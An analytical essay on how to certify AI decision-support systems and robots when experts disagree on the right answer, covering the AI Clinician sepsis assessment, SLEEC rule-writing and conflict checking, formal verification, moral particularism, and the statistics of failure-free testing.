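Doctors who treat sepsis must make patient-specific trade-offs every few hours. The infection can make a patient's blood pressure fall until organs fail, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood. Too much fluid builds up in the body and can also make organs fail, while too much vasopressor can raise the pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. Nobody knows the best combination for an individual patient.

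In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The system's developers took the records of 17,083 intensive care patients from a Boston database covering 2001 to 2012 and split each patient's data into four-hour blocks. For every block, the system assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment. The reward function gave points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and took points away if not.

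The researchers hoped to try the system in British hospitals, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. They first needed evidence that it was safe.

### Four ways to get the dose wrong

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed one such system using Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). The group included developers of the system and safety engineers from York. An AMLAS assessment starts from the setting in which people will use the system. The team identifies the hazards there, turns them into safety requirements, and works out what the model has to do to meet them. The team then tests the model, changing and retesting it if necessary. Each requirement on the model can therefore be traced back to a harm. Festor and colleagues did not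 cover two parts of AMLAS, data management and testing in the field.

The requirements were hard to write because specialists have no consensus on dosing in sepsis, and no simulator was good enough to explore the limits without putting patients at risk. The team used expert opinion and published research to define four scenarios, each involving too little or too much of one or both treatments.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Choice classed as unsafe | How often clinicians made it |
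|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | The maximum vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure of 55 or less, venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | Blood pressure of 75 or more, venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | The maximum fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

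Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat. Venous pressure is central venous pressure, which is measured in the large veins near the heart and roughly indicates how full the circulation is. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

The records contained 984,269 dosing decisions. For each one, the team compared the clinicians' choice with what the AI Clinician would have recommended. No clear line separates low blood pressure from normal, so they repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs. The system made unsafe choices less often than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, which was rare, the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe choices, about 2.2% of the total, and the system made 20,079. The statistical test probably overstates how certain these differences are, because it treats every choice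 as independent although one patient can contribute dozens.

The clinicians' four counts in the table also sum to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total in the paper's text. Some choices could have been counted under two scenarios, but overlap between A and C can account for at most 356 of the difference. The other 644 would have to be choices that gave a patient the maximum of both treatments, so a mistyped digit seems more likely. The conclusion holds with either total, because the higher one would make the system look better against the clinicians, but a certifier would still want to know which is right.

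### A price on unsafe choices

The team then changed the reward function to deduct 30 points for any choice that matched one of the scenarios, and trained the system again. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the system's recommendations. The retrained system made 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps to treat low blood pressure that the original system would have left untreated.

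A penalty discourages a choice without forbidding it, which is one reason why 18,929 remained. In some cases, the algorithm's estimated gain in survival may have outweighed the 30-point penalty. In others, the system may have been unable to tell patients apart, because it groups them into 750 states and gives everyone in a state the same advice.

The penalty is itself a trade-off, because it determines how many unsafe choices count as much as a death. The team chose it for its effect on the software and did not ask patients or doctors how much each harm mattered. The same problem arose in OVISS, a more recent reinforcement-learning study in sepsis, which deducted 20 points for a death and awarded 1 for reducing the dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, objects that these weights were not empirically calibrated and that small rewards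 can accumulate. If later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, twenty dose reductions would cancel out the penalty for a death.

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy, meaning its expected total reward. The median was 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. The team concluded that the system had become safer without losing much performance. In *Rewards and reprimands*, a University of York blog post for general readers, they described the result as "great performance (in terms of expected patient survival)".

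The figures don't quite support that description. As the paper acknowledges, the new reward function includes the penalties, so the retrained system's value would be expected to fall even if just as many patients survived. The 9.5-point drop could come entirely from the penalties or partly from lower survival. Reporting survival separately would have helped distinguish the two.

### Judging a policy from old records

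A more serious uncertainty is how to estimate these values at all, since no doctor had treated a patient on the system's advice. The team used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would perform from the records of patients treated under another. A common method gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have recommended. Such patients become scarce quickly as the number of decisions grows. If doctors agree with the system half the time, independently in each four-hour block, only about one patient in a million will receive the recommended treatment for 20 blocks in a row, or just over three days.

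The patients who do match may also differ from the rest in ways the records don't show. Suppose 100 patients have low blood pressure and identical measurements. Doctors leave 60 untreated because those patients look well, and 6 die. They treat the other 40, who look worse, and 12 die. The death rate is 10% without treatment and 30% with it, so an algorithm given only the measurements will learn to leave all 100 untreated, including the 40 who most needed help.

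Statisticians call this confounding. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, observe that reinforcement learning from hospital records assumes no unmeasured confounding, an assumption that is rarely true. Confounding also weakens the best-known finding about the AI Clinician, that mortality was lowest among patients whose treatment had matched its advice. Festor and colleagues resampled their data 2,000 times to put ranges around their estimates, but resampling cannot remove a bias present in every sample. Some newer work is more cautious. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* treats its learned policy as a source of hypotheses, not as a rule for treatment.

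Dividing records into blocks of time can also make cause and effect appear reversed. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examines this error in patients on insulin infusions. A nurse might measure high blood sugar at 1:10 and increase the insulin at 1:25. If both events fall in the same block, a common way of processing the data pairs the new dose with measurements from the block before. The high reading that prompted the extra insulin then looks like a result of it. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of the pairs they studied.

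Frost and colleagues then trained algorithms in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where they could check the predictions. The algorithms that learned from four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician that had generated the records, but off-policy evaluation on these blocks predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved. When the researchers kept the original timings, the predictions were reasonably accurate.

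That result is encouraging for evaluation from records, but the task was easier in the simulator than in a hospital. The simulated clinician had no unrecorded bedside impressions, so the hidden confounding in the example of the 100 patients could not arise. The AI Clinician also used four-hour blocks, though an experiment on blood sugar can't show how much this affected it. For sepsis, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) obtained the best overall results with steps of one or two hours.

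### Inside the limits

Nobody certified the AI Clinician, and Festor and colleagues describe the original as a proof of concept not meant for real use. Their assessment could have supported a narrow certificate stating that, on these records, the retrained system recommends four kinds of extreme dosing less often than clinicians chose them. That finding is useful because a system that failed such a test should not proceed toward clinical use.

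The claim does not apply to most decisions, however. At most 158,028 of the 984,269 points, or 16%, met the conditions for any scenario, and the true number is lower if scenarios overlap. At the rest, no dose could count as unsafe. For example, a blood pressure of 60 is too high for scenarios A and C and too low for B and D, so all 25 dose combinations that the system can recommend would pass, from neither treatment to the maximum of both. Doctors treating sepsis usually aim for a pressure of about 65, so they make many of their difficult choices in the range that the scenarios leave out.

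The limits are loose even where they apply. If the patient's pressure is 50 and the system recommends no vasopressor, 20 mL of fluid an hour is unsafe under scenario A but 21 mL is not, even though the two amounts are nearly the same.

Experts seem to agree much more about extreme doses than about the doses in between. For a later simulation, researchers from the same group wrote safe and unsafe advice for six imaginary patients, and doctors who tried out the cases agreed with the labels 93% of the time, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. But when 38 physicians prescribed for the six patients before seeing any advice, their doses varied widely, as Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Clinical trials have not settled which doses are best either.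 Nguyen and colleagues review recent randomised trials that compared smaller and larger volumes of fluid after the initial treatment and found no difference in mortality. Average mortality could be the same even if some patients need more fluid and others need less.

A list of extreme doses can also miss a dangerous jump between two consecutive doses that are each acceptable, and none of the four scenarios would catch this. Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, had already built a safety case for another sepsis system around sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Festor and colleagues accept that a finished system would need more scenarios, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

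### When clinicians chose the unsafe dose

Scenario A accounts for about seven in ten of the clinicians' unsafe choices, and clinicians chose unsafely in more than half of the cases where Scenario A applied. Either the clinicians in these intensive care units routinely neglected dangerous blood pressure, or many of them had reasons that the scenario doesn't capture.

Festor and colleagues trained another model to predict when clinicians would make an unsafe choice, then looked at which features it relied on. In scenario A, untreated patients tended to be awake, with less organ failure and low lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The team suggests that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the other untreated patients were probably dying, and their doctors had stopped active treatment. The team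 tried to exclude such patients but expected a few remained.

Doctors can also keep a patient's blood pressure high deliberately. After some kinds of bleeding around the brain, the arteries go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to keep blood flowing through them. Patients with traumatic brain injuries sometimes need high blood pressure as well.

Other choices are harder to defend. In scenario B, the sickest patients may have stayed on a high dose of vasopressor because nobody remembered to reduce it. In scenario D, clinicians often gave large volumes of fluid to patients who were passing little urine. This practice is common, but it may harm patients without helping their kidneys.

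The penalty is 30 points in all these cases, so it discourages justified exceptions as well as oversights. The retrained system could therefore be less suitable than the original for a patient with a brain haemorrhage while scoring better on safety. The count of unsafe choices would also fall if the system stopped making exceptions. To tell whether a lower count is an improvement, a certifier would need to know how many of the clinicians' 21,489 choices were mistakes, which the records don't show.

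### What happened to the AI Clinician

The system did move closer to clinical use. In a first study, researchers ran it in shadow mode, showing off-duty intensive care doctors its recommendations for batches of real patients' data. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a planned second study, which would put the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units in two NHS trusts. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, doctors would record whether each dose seemed appropriate, too high or too low, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically. The study, with an estimated 64 participants, would test whether the system could run there in real time, in preparation for a large randomised trial.

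The bedside study was due to run from February to June 2023. The registry data in *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) date from that February and list the study's status as unknown. In May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still described the lack of randomised trials of "AI clinicians" as a major barrier to their use.

The 2025 simulation does not fill this gap. The physicians in it stopped most of the unsafe recommendations or asked for a second opinion, but the researchers had invented the advice, so the experiment tested the physicians rather than the AI Clinician. Festor and colleagues also concede that a critic could call their definition of "unsafe" subjective, since sepsis treatment has no ground truth.

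Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that used reinforcement learning on existing health records. Three tested their system prospectively in people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

### A conversational agent in NHS hospitals

Systems that talk to patients, like Dora, can fail in other ways. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a doctoral thesis from York, begins with a taxonomy of these failures. Its software branch follows the steps of a conversation. The agent may mishear the patient, misunderstand the words it heard, choose the wrong next step or phrase its reply badly, and its interface may confuse people. Faults in the model or its training data can cause several of these failures. Other branches cover the hardware, the user and the environment, such as where a patient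 is calling from.

Aftab developed the method on smaller examples and then applied it to Hinata, an agent that NHS hospitals already use, with data on cataract symptoms. The hazard analysis uses a technique called SHARD, in which the analyst asks what would happen if each flow of information in the system were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. These flows include the patient's speech, the agent's interpretation of it, and a human supervisor's decisions.

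Aftab used the answers to derive requirements for the whole system, the model that interprets language, and that model's data. The safety case, drawn in GSN, follows the same layers, and separate confidence arguments support items such as the data on cataract symptoms. By including data, the safety case goes further than the assessment of the AI Clinician, which left out data management.

Aftab then interviewed stakeholders, who broadly agreed that the hazards were realistic and saw machine learning as a source of new safety concerns. They also discussed the importance of good data, the value of human review as a safeguard, and the safety case's usefulness for governance and trust. Aftab concludes that the method helps identify context-dependent failures and makes requirements easier to trace. Such interviews can show that the listed hazards are credible, but they are weaker evidence that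 the list is complete.

A context-dependent failure is also different from a context-dependent trade-off. If a patient says that her eye doesn't hurt and the agent records that it does, a nurse makes an unnecessary call. If she says that it hurts and the agent records that it doesn't, the mistake may hide an infection that could blind her. Context determines how serious each error is, but both are errors, and anyone can check the record against the recording. Testers therefore have a ground truth for this part of Hinata, whereas Festor and colleagues had none for doses in sepsis.

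One of the thesis's smaller examples, an agent that advises pregnant women with diabetes on insulin, comes closer to a trade-off. Its safety case covers two hazards separately, giving an incorrect dose and failing to give one. An agent that declines to answer whenever it is unsure will give fewer wrong doses but leave more women without advice. Each hazard could stay within its own limit without anyone having justified the balance between them. That balance depends partly on how uncertain the agent has to be before it declines. A woman whose blood sugar is slightly high and who can reach her clinic within minutes loses little when the agent declines, but one whose blood sugar is very high on a Saturday night may lose much more.

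## Can the exceptions be written down as rules?

A developer could handle the Saturday night case by writing the exception as a rule. When the insulin agent is unsure, it would decline to advise unless the woman's blood sugar is very high and her clinic is closed. It would then connect her to an on-call doctor. If developers could write down enough exceptions like this, a certifier could read them, ask the people affected whether they agree, and check that the software follows them.

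Researchers at York and elsewhere have worked on this idea mainly for robots, using what they call SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Decision-support software only advises, but its recommendations are responses to a situation, as a robot's actions are, so much of the method also applies to it.

### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, illustrate the method with a robot that helps people dress at home. A group of users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers starts from principles such as autonomy and privacy. These are too abstract for a robot to follow, so the group looks for a concrete proxy for each one. Following the user's instructions, for instance, is a proxy for respecting her autonomy. The group then matches the proxies to the robot's abilities. This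 robot can recognise speech and work the curtains, so a simple first rule is to open the curtains when the user asks.

Next the group looks for ways in which the rule could do harm. If the user is undressed, obeying her would expose her to the street. The group decides which principle matters more in that situation and adds an exception, which the researchers call a defeater. They examine the new rule for harm in the same way, and continue until nobody raises another concern. The finished rule has two exceptions:

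- When the user asks, open the curtains,
- unless she is undressed, in which case keep them closed and tell her why,
- unless she is highly distressed, in which case open them.

A rule containing "unless" can leave open what happens when the exception applies. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, consider the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It means that she attends if she is not in Rome, but it doesn't settle what she does in Rome, where she might still join by video. Similarly, "unless she is undressed" doesn't by itself specify what the robot should do for an undressed user, so each exception needs its own "in which case". With these added, the curtain rule becomes three statements that a computer can apply. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. If she is undressed but not highly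 distressed, it keeps them closed and explains. If she is undressed and highly distressed, it opens them.

The order of the exceptions matters too. Suppose a lawyer in the group adds another exception, which keeps the curtains closed when people outside can see in. One morning the user is undressed and highly distressed, and there are people at the bus stop opposite. The exception for distress requires the robot to open the curtains, and the lawyer's exception forbids it. Whichever exception comes last overrides the other. Logic can't supply the right order, so the group has to decide whether calming her matters more than keeping strangers from seeing her naked. The notation at least forces them to decide, and it leaves a record that others can dispute.

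Being undressed and being distressed are also matters of degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A user in a loose dressing gown might then count as 0.4 undressed. But someone still has to decide how much distress outweighs a given degree of exposure, which is again the problem of choosing a threshold.

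### Looking for clashes

Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways, so no group can review every situation by hand. The researchers therefore write the rules in a small formal language, built around "when", "then" and "unless" with optional time limits, and have a computer search them for faults. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that looks for four kinds of fault.

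| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation the robot can't obey every rule | One rule requires it to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids this for 40 minutes |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would change nothing | "Open within 30 minutes" adds nothing if the robot must signal at once and open within 20 minutes of the signal |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something the robot is meant to do | After a fall it must call for help within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it can't stay for half an hour |
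| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something bad | No rule stops it from undressing the user when the curtains are already open |

Some conflicts appear only when events happen at particular times. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, the robot has to open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, but a certain request bars it from opening them for the next 30 minutes. If the request comes five minutes after the call, the robot has five minutes left in which it can obey both rules, but if the request comes ten minutes after the call, it has none. A lawyer and a nurse who each wrote one of these rules could easily miss the conflict.

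The computer's output can be hard for the same lawyer and nurse to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to explain it. This is convenient, but a wrong explanation could lead them to fix the wrong thing.

Repairs can also involve trade-offs. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes. If the user is on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless she does not agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes. If the alarm sounds one minute after she has fallen and refused help, the first rule requires a call within the next two minutes, but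 the second forbids one for the next three.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the clash, but it also lets the robot call against her wishes after a minute even when there is no fire. Lifting the ban only when the alarm sounds would have respected her refusal the rest of the time. A certifier cannot tell from "no conflicts found" which repair the group chose or what the user lost by it.

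They also found a more dangerous fault. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the original rule would have stopped the robot from calling for help when she needed it most. The revised rule applies the ban only if she responds, so the robot must now be able to ask whether she is all right and recognise an answer.

There is some evidence that such tools find real faults. Feng and colleagues tested their tool on 233 rules for nine systems, after the people who wrote the rules had reviewed them by hand. It found 38 genuine insufficiencies, 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 cases of over-restriction. These add up to 68 faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The system closest to medical decision support, DAISY, directs patients through triage in an emergency department. The tool checked DAISY's 26 rules in about 30 seconds and found one conflict, one redundancy and five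 insufficiencies.

The rule-writers co-authored the paper, though they worked separately from the people who built the tool. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether another careful reading would have found as much. Still, all nine sets of rules had gaps, even after experts had discussed and agreed on them. The tool can find a gap only if someone has first described the bad outcome to look for, so the rules may well have other gaps. The experts also sometimes had to argue about whether an outcome, such as patients being able to disconnect their health sensors, was bad.

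### Proving that a machine follows its rules

A consistent set of rules is of little use if the system doesn't follow it. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have worked on proving that autonomous systems make the ethical choices their designers specified. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes one of their systems, ETHAN, which is meant for exceptional circumstances. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it affects. ETHAN then ranks the plans using an ethical policy for the current context. For example, the policy for a drone with a failing engine might rank hitting a person as worse than hitting a parked car.

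The researchers used model checking, in which a computer works through all the ways a system can behave. They proved that if ETHAN chooses a plan that violates a principle, every other available plan is worse. This is much stronger than a good test result, because a test covers only a sample of situations. The proof is also relevant to trade-offs because it compares the available plans. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that researchers often classify a machine's choices simply as ethical or unethical, which doesn't help when every option does some harm.

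The proof assumes that the planner's labels and the policy's ranking are right. The researchers also assumed that other tests or proofs would already have shown that the system behaves ethically in normal circumstances. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) notes that model checking can work directly on a program only if the computer can determine every way the program might run. That is realistic for a compact program with explicit beliefs and goals, but nobody can do it for all the conversations a language model might have.

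Verification is also limited by what the machine perceives. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), the current checker examines the same code that the agent will run, which rules out a mismatch between the program and a simplified model of it. But the properties it proves can concern what the agent believes, for example that it will eventually believe it has reached its destination. For the dressing robot, a proof might establish that it never opens the curtains on request while it believes that a calm user is undressed. If the robot's vision system misclassifies a towel as a dress, the robot will expose her without violating that property.

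Newer work lets proofs cover more situations. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a logic by Priya and Rao for stating obligations over time, and a method by Ghosh and Smith that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and allows for changing surroundings. Ghosh and Smith demonstrated their method on an autonomous aircraft. Like the proof about ETHAN, these proofs still depend on norms that people supply.

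Developers also have to implement the rules correctly. Calinescu and colleagues describe a check on a design for their care robot, which found that the robot could take five minutes to call for help after a fall if it was busy fetching ingredients. But as they describe it, the safeguard that would enforce the revised rule blocks the call unless the user agrees, which would bring back the problem of the unconscious user. This may only be loose wording, but a certifier would have to find out.

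These methods usefully divide the certifier's work. Ordinary tests can measure how often the camera correctly detects whether the user is dressed, because that has a ground truth. A proof can sometimes settle whether the robot follows its rules. The certifier still has to judge whether the rules are good enough.

### Dancy's objection

Philosophers were debating lists of moral rules long before people wanted to program them into robots. Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on having a suitable set of principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the main argument for this view is that reasons depend on context. A consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not matter at all.

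The curtain rule, for example, treats the user's distress as a reason to open the curtains. But she may be distressed because she thinks a man is watching her from the garden, and want the curtains open so that she can check. If she is undressed and there is a man in the garden, her distress is then a reason to keep the curtains closed. The group could add an exception for fear of being watched, but some further circumstance could reverse that one too. Similarly, in medicine, a longer life is normally a reason for treatment, but it may be a reason against treatment for a patient who dreads spending more months on a ventilator.

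Townsend and colleagues took their definition of a defeater partly from Dancy, who trusts rules much less than they do. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, Dancy calls principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need and that might even lead to error.

If Dancy is right about reasons, no finite list of exceptions can be guaranteed to cover every case. But his argument is only that any consideration could change direction in some possible case, and some considerations may never do so in practice. The argument doesn't show how often a particular list will fail. A list for one robot in one flat might work for years, while a list for everyone with cancer might fail every week. Certifiers seldom ask for a guarantee; the hospital with the hip software, for example, accepted 95%.

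One reply from generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, is that reasons may change with context in regular ways that people can write down. On a common reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the act is consistent with the moral law, so a single condition captures how the reason depends on context. Dancy answers that if reasons really depend on context, any principle that happened to fit them all would be a "cosmic accident".

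Some people reliably judge well in situations they have never met before. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that this would be impossible unless only a finite number of considerations mattered, with a finite number of exceptions that follow a pattern. Their critics reply that even wise people can fail when circumstances are utterly new, so wise people's success doesn't require a complete set of principles. Even if the argument is sound, I find it hard to see how a certifier could use it, because a wise person may grasp the principles only implicitly and a certifier needs them written down.

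Other philosophers keep the principles short and hedge them, as in "other things being equal, lying is wrong." Richard Holton's version adds an unspoken "that's it", so a lie is wrong if no other principle overrides this one in that case. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that such principles apply in normal conditions, which is why a bluff in a game doesn't count against the rule about lying. These seem to me good descriptions of how people use principles, but they are much less useful to an engineer. "Open the curtains when asked, other things being equal" is true for nearly everyone, but the robot can't apply it until someone specifies when other things are not equal.

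Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can fully specify a principle, because a version covering every circumstance would be impossibly long. Calinescu and colleagues list deciding when a set of rules is "sufficient" as an open problem, and call for formal criteria for when to stop. For now, the group stops when nobody has another concern, so the stopping point depends a good deal on who takes part.

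### Rules and standards

Lawmakers have long had to choose between spelling out everything a law requires and leaving some of it to judgement. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is fixed before people act, whereas a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets its content afterwards, when a court decides what care the driver should have taken. Rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to apply, both for the driver, who has to predict what a court would decide, and for the court.

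Kaplow treats the amount of detail in an instruction as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A curtain rule with twenty exceptions is still a rule, while an instruction as short as "Open the curtains when a considerate carer would" is a standard.

These costs favour rules for software, because a developer can write a rule once and the software can apply it millions of times. But at that scale, the software will also encounter cases that the rule doesn't fit. Most doctors will never see a combination of circumstances that occurs once in a million patients. A system that advises ten million patients will encounter it about ten times, and if the rule is wrong for that combination, the system will give the same bad advice each time.

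A certifying body can check a rule before the system is used by reading the text, searching for conflicts, and proving or testing that the software complies. It can't check compliance with a standard in the same way, because part of the standard's content is settled only when people later judge particular cases. A certificate stating that a system "will take reasonable care" would be a forecast of those judgments. Evidence such as a panel's verdicts on past cases, or tests that vary the prompts given to a language model, could support the forecast, but it would still not be a finding that the system meets a stated requirement.

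Certification can still use a standard. The standard can apply to the choice of rule, as in the BIG argument, where Habli and colleagues expect developers to justify their trade-offs to the people affected. It can also apply to people, for example if a certificate required the hospital to appoint someone to decide with reasonable care the cases that the rules don't fit, and to record each decision. Some of those decisions would become new exceptions, and the certifier would then have to check the amended rules for new conflicts.

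Some trade-offs also need fewer exceptions than they seem to. If software for anticoagulants takes the patient's values as an input, one threshold rule can cover people who weigh clots and bleeds differently. But the developer may not have anticipated a patient who is about to spend the winter at an Antarctic research station, where a bleed that her local hospital could treat might kill her.

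## What can tests prove when no answer is agreed to be right?

A developer may never think to write a rule for the Antarctic patient, but a tester who runs the software on enough cases might come across someone like her. Testers don't need a list of exceptions, but they do need a way to recognise a failure. The arithmetic is simplest when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, such as recommending a drug when the patient's record lists an allergy to it.

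### How many clean trials?

Suppose the software fails in a proportion p of cases, and the tester tries n independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, a test of 520 cases will come out clean 59% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence that the software does better than that. The chance drops below 5% at 2,995 cases. A tester who sees 2,995 cases without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about

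3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, and can apply it separately to subgroups such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. It takes 299 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, and 29,956 to show one below 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect result on it would not establish a rate below 1 in 1,000.

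Where the right balance varies with context, a certifier may want separate evidence for each context. With 50 contexts and 2,995 trials in each, that means about 150,000 trials. Even then, if the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 everywhere, two or three of the 50 contexts would probably pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 50 at once, the tester would need about 6,900 failure-free trials in each, or 345,000 in total.

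The same test often rejects good software. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases has a tenth of the failure rate the requirement allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. It would probably fail the test in about 13 of the 50 contexts. The tester could allow one failure per context, but would then need about 4,700 trials in each.

These figures also assume that the trials are independent. Testers often write prompts in families from a common template, and a system that handles one prompt in a family well tends to handle the others well too. Kaur's rough correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. If the 2,995 cases came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 1,580 independent ones.

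Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's examples, an expert team's search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But someone has to measure the 90% by trying the search on a system known to be unsafe, and people may not agree on which systems are unsafe when the trade-off is disputed.

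### When the mix of cases changes

Software that advises on anticoagulants might give bad advice to one in 20 patients with severe kidney failure and to nobody else. In a general clinic where two patients in 1,000 have severe kidney failure, the software would fail once in 10,000 cases and would probably pass a test of 2,995 cases. If a kidney clinic then bought it because of that result, and half of that clinic's patients had severe kidney failure, the software would fail there once in 40 cases.

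Kaur shows that a clean result on one mix of cases puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another, unless the tester adds an assumption linking the two. The failures could all belong to a type of case that is very rare in the test and very common in the new setting. More trials of the old mix would not rule this out.

Reliability engineers call the expected mix of cases an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. In the paper's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. It would succeed about 84% of the time for a user who asks four questions of the first kind for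 every one of the second, and about 62% of the time for a user with the opposite mix.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) concludes that reliability belongs to a model together with its users, and that a profile has to cover how people phrase their requests as well as what they request. In one experiment that Zhao cites, changing only the format of the prompts moved a Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If the provider updates the model, the old trials also describe a system that nobody uses any more.

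The profile also affects which faults are worth fixing. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use, on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A developer who adds dozens of rare exceptions to a set of rules may likewise do less good than one who corrects a single common mistake.

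An assessor can use evidence from one context in another by stating how the two are linked. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does this for autonomous vehicles driven first in autumn and winter, then in spring and summer. The method starts from a belief, held with a stated confidence, that the failure rate in each period is below some small level, and combines it with the failure-free driving observed in both. The belief may come from earlier safety arguments, past operation or cautious engineering judgement. A reviewer who doubts it has little reason to accept the result, but can see which assumption to dispute.

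### Who decides how much failure to tolerate?

This arithmetic doesn't establish that 1 in 1,000 is a low enough rate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) point out that no major set of AI rules defines acceptable risk as a number, and they propose a two-stage certification framework. First, a competent authority sets the highest failure probability it will tolerate and the range of inputs to which that limit applies. The developer then tests the system and receives a certificate if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit. The tests don't require access to the system's internal workings, so an outside body could repeat them.

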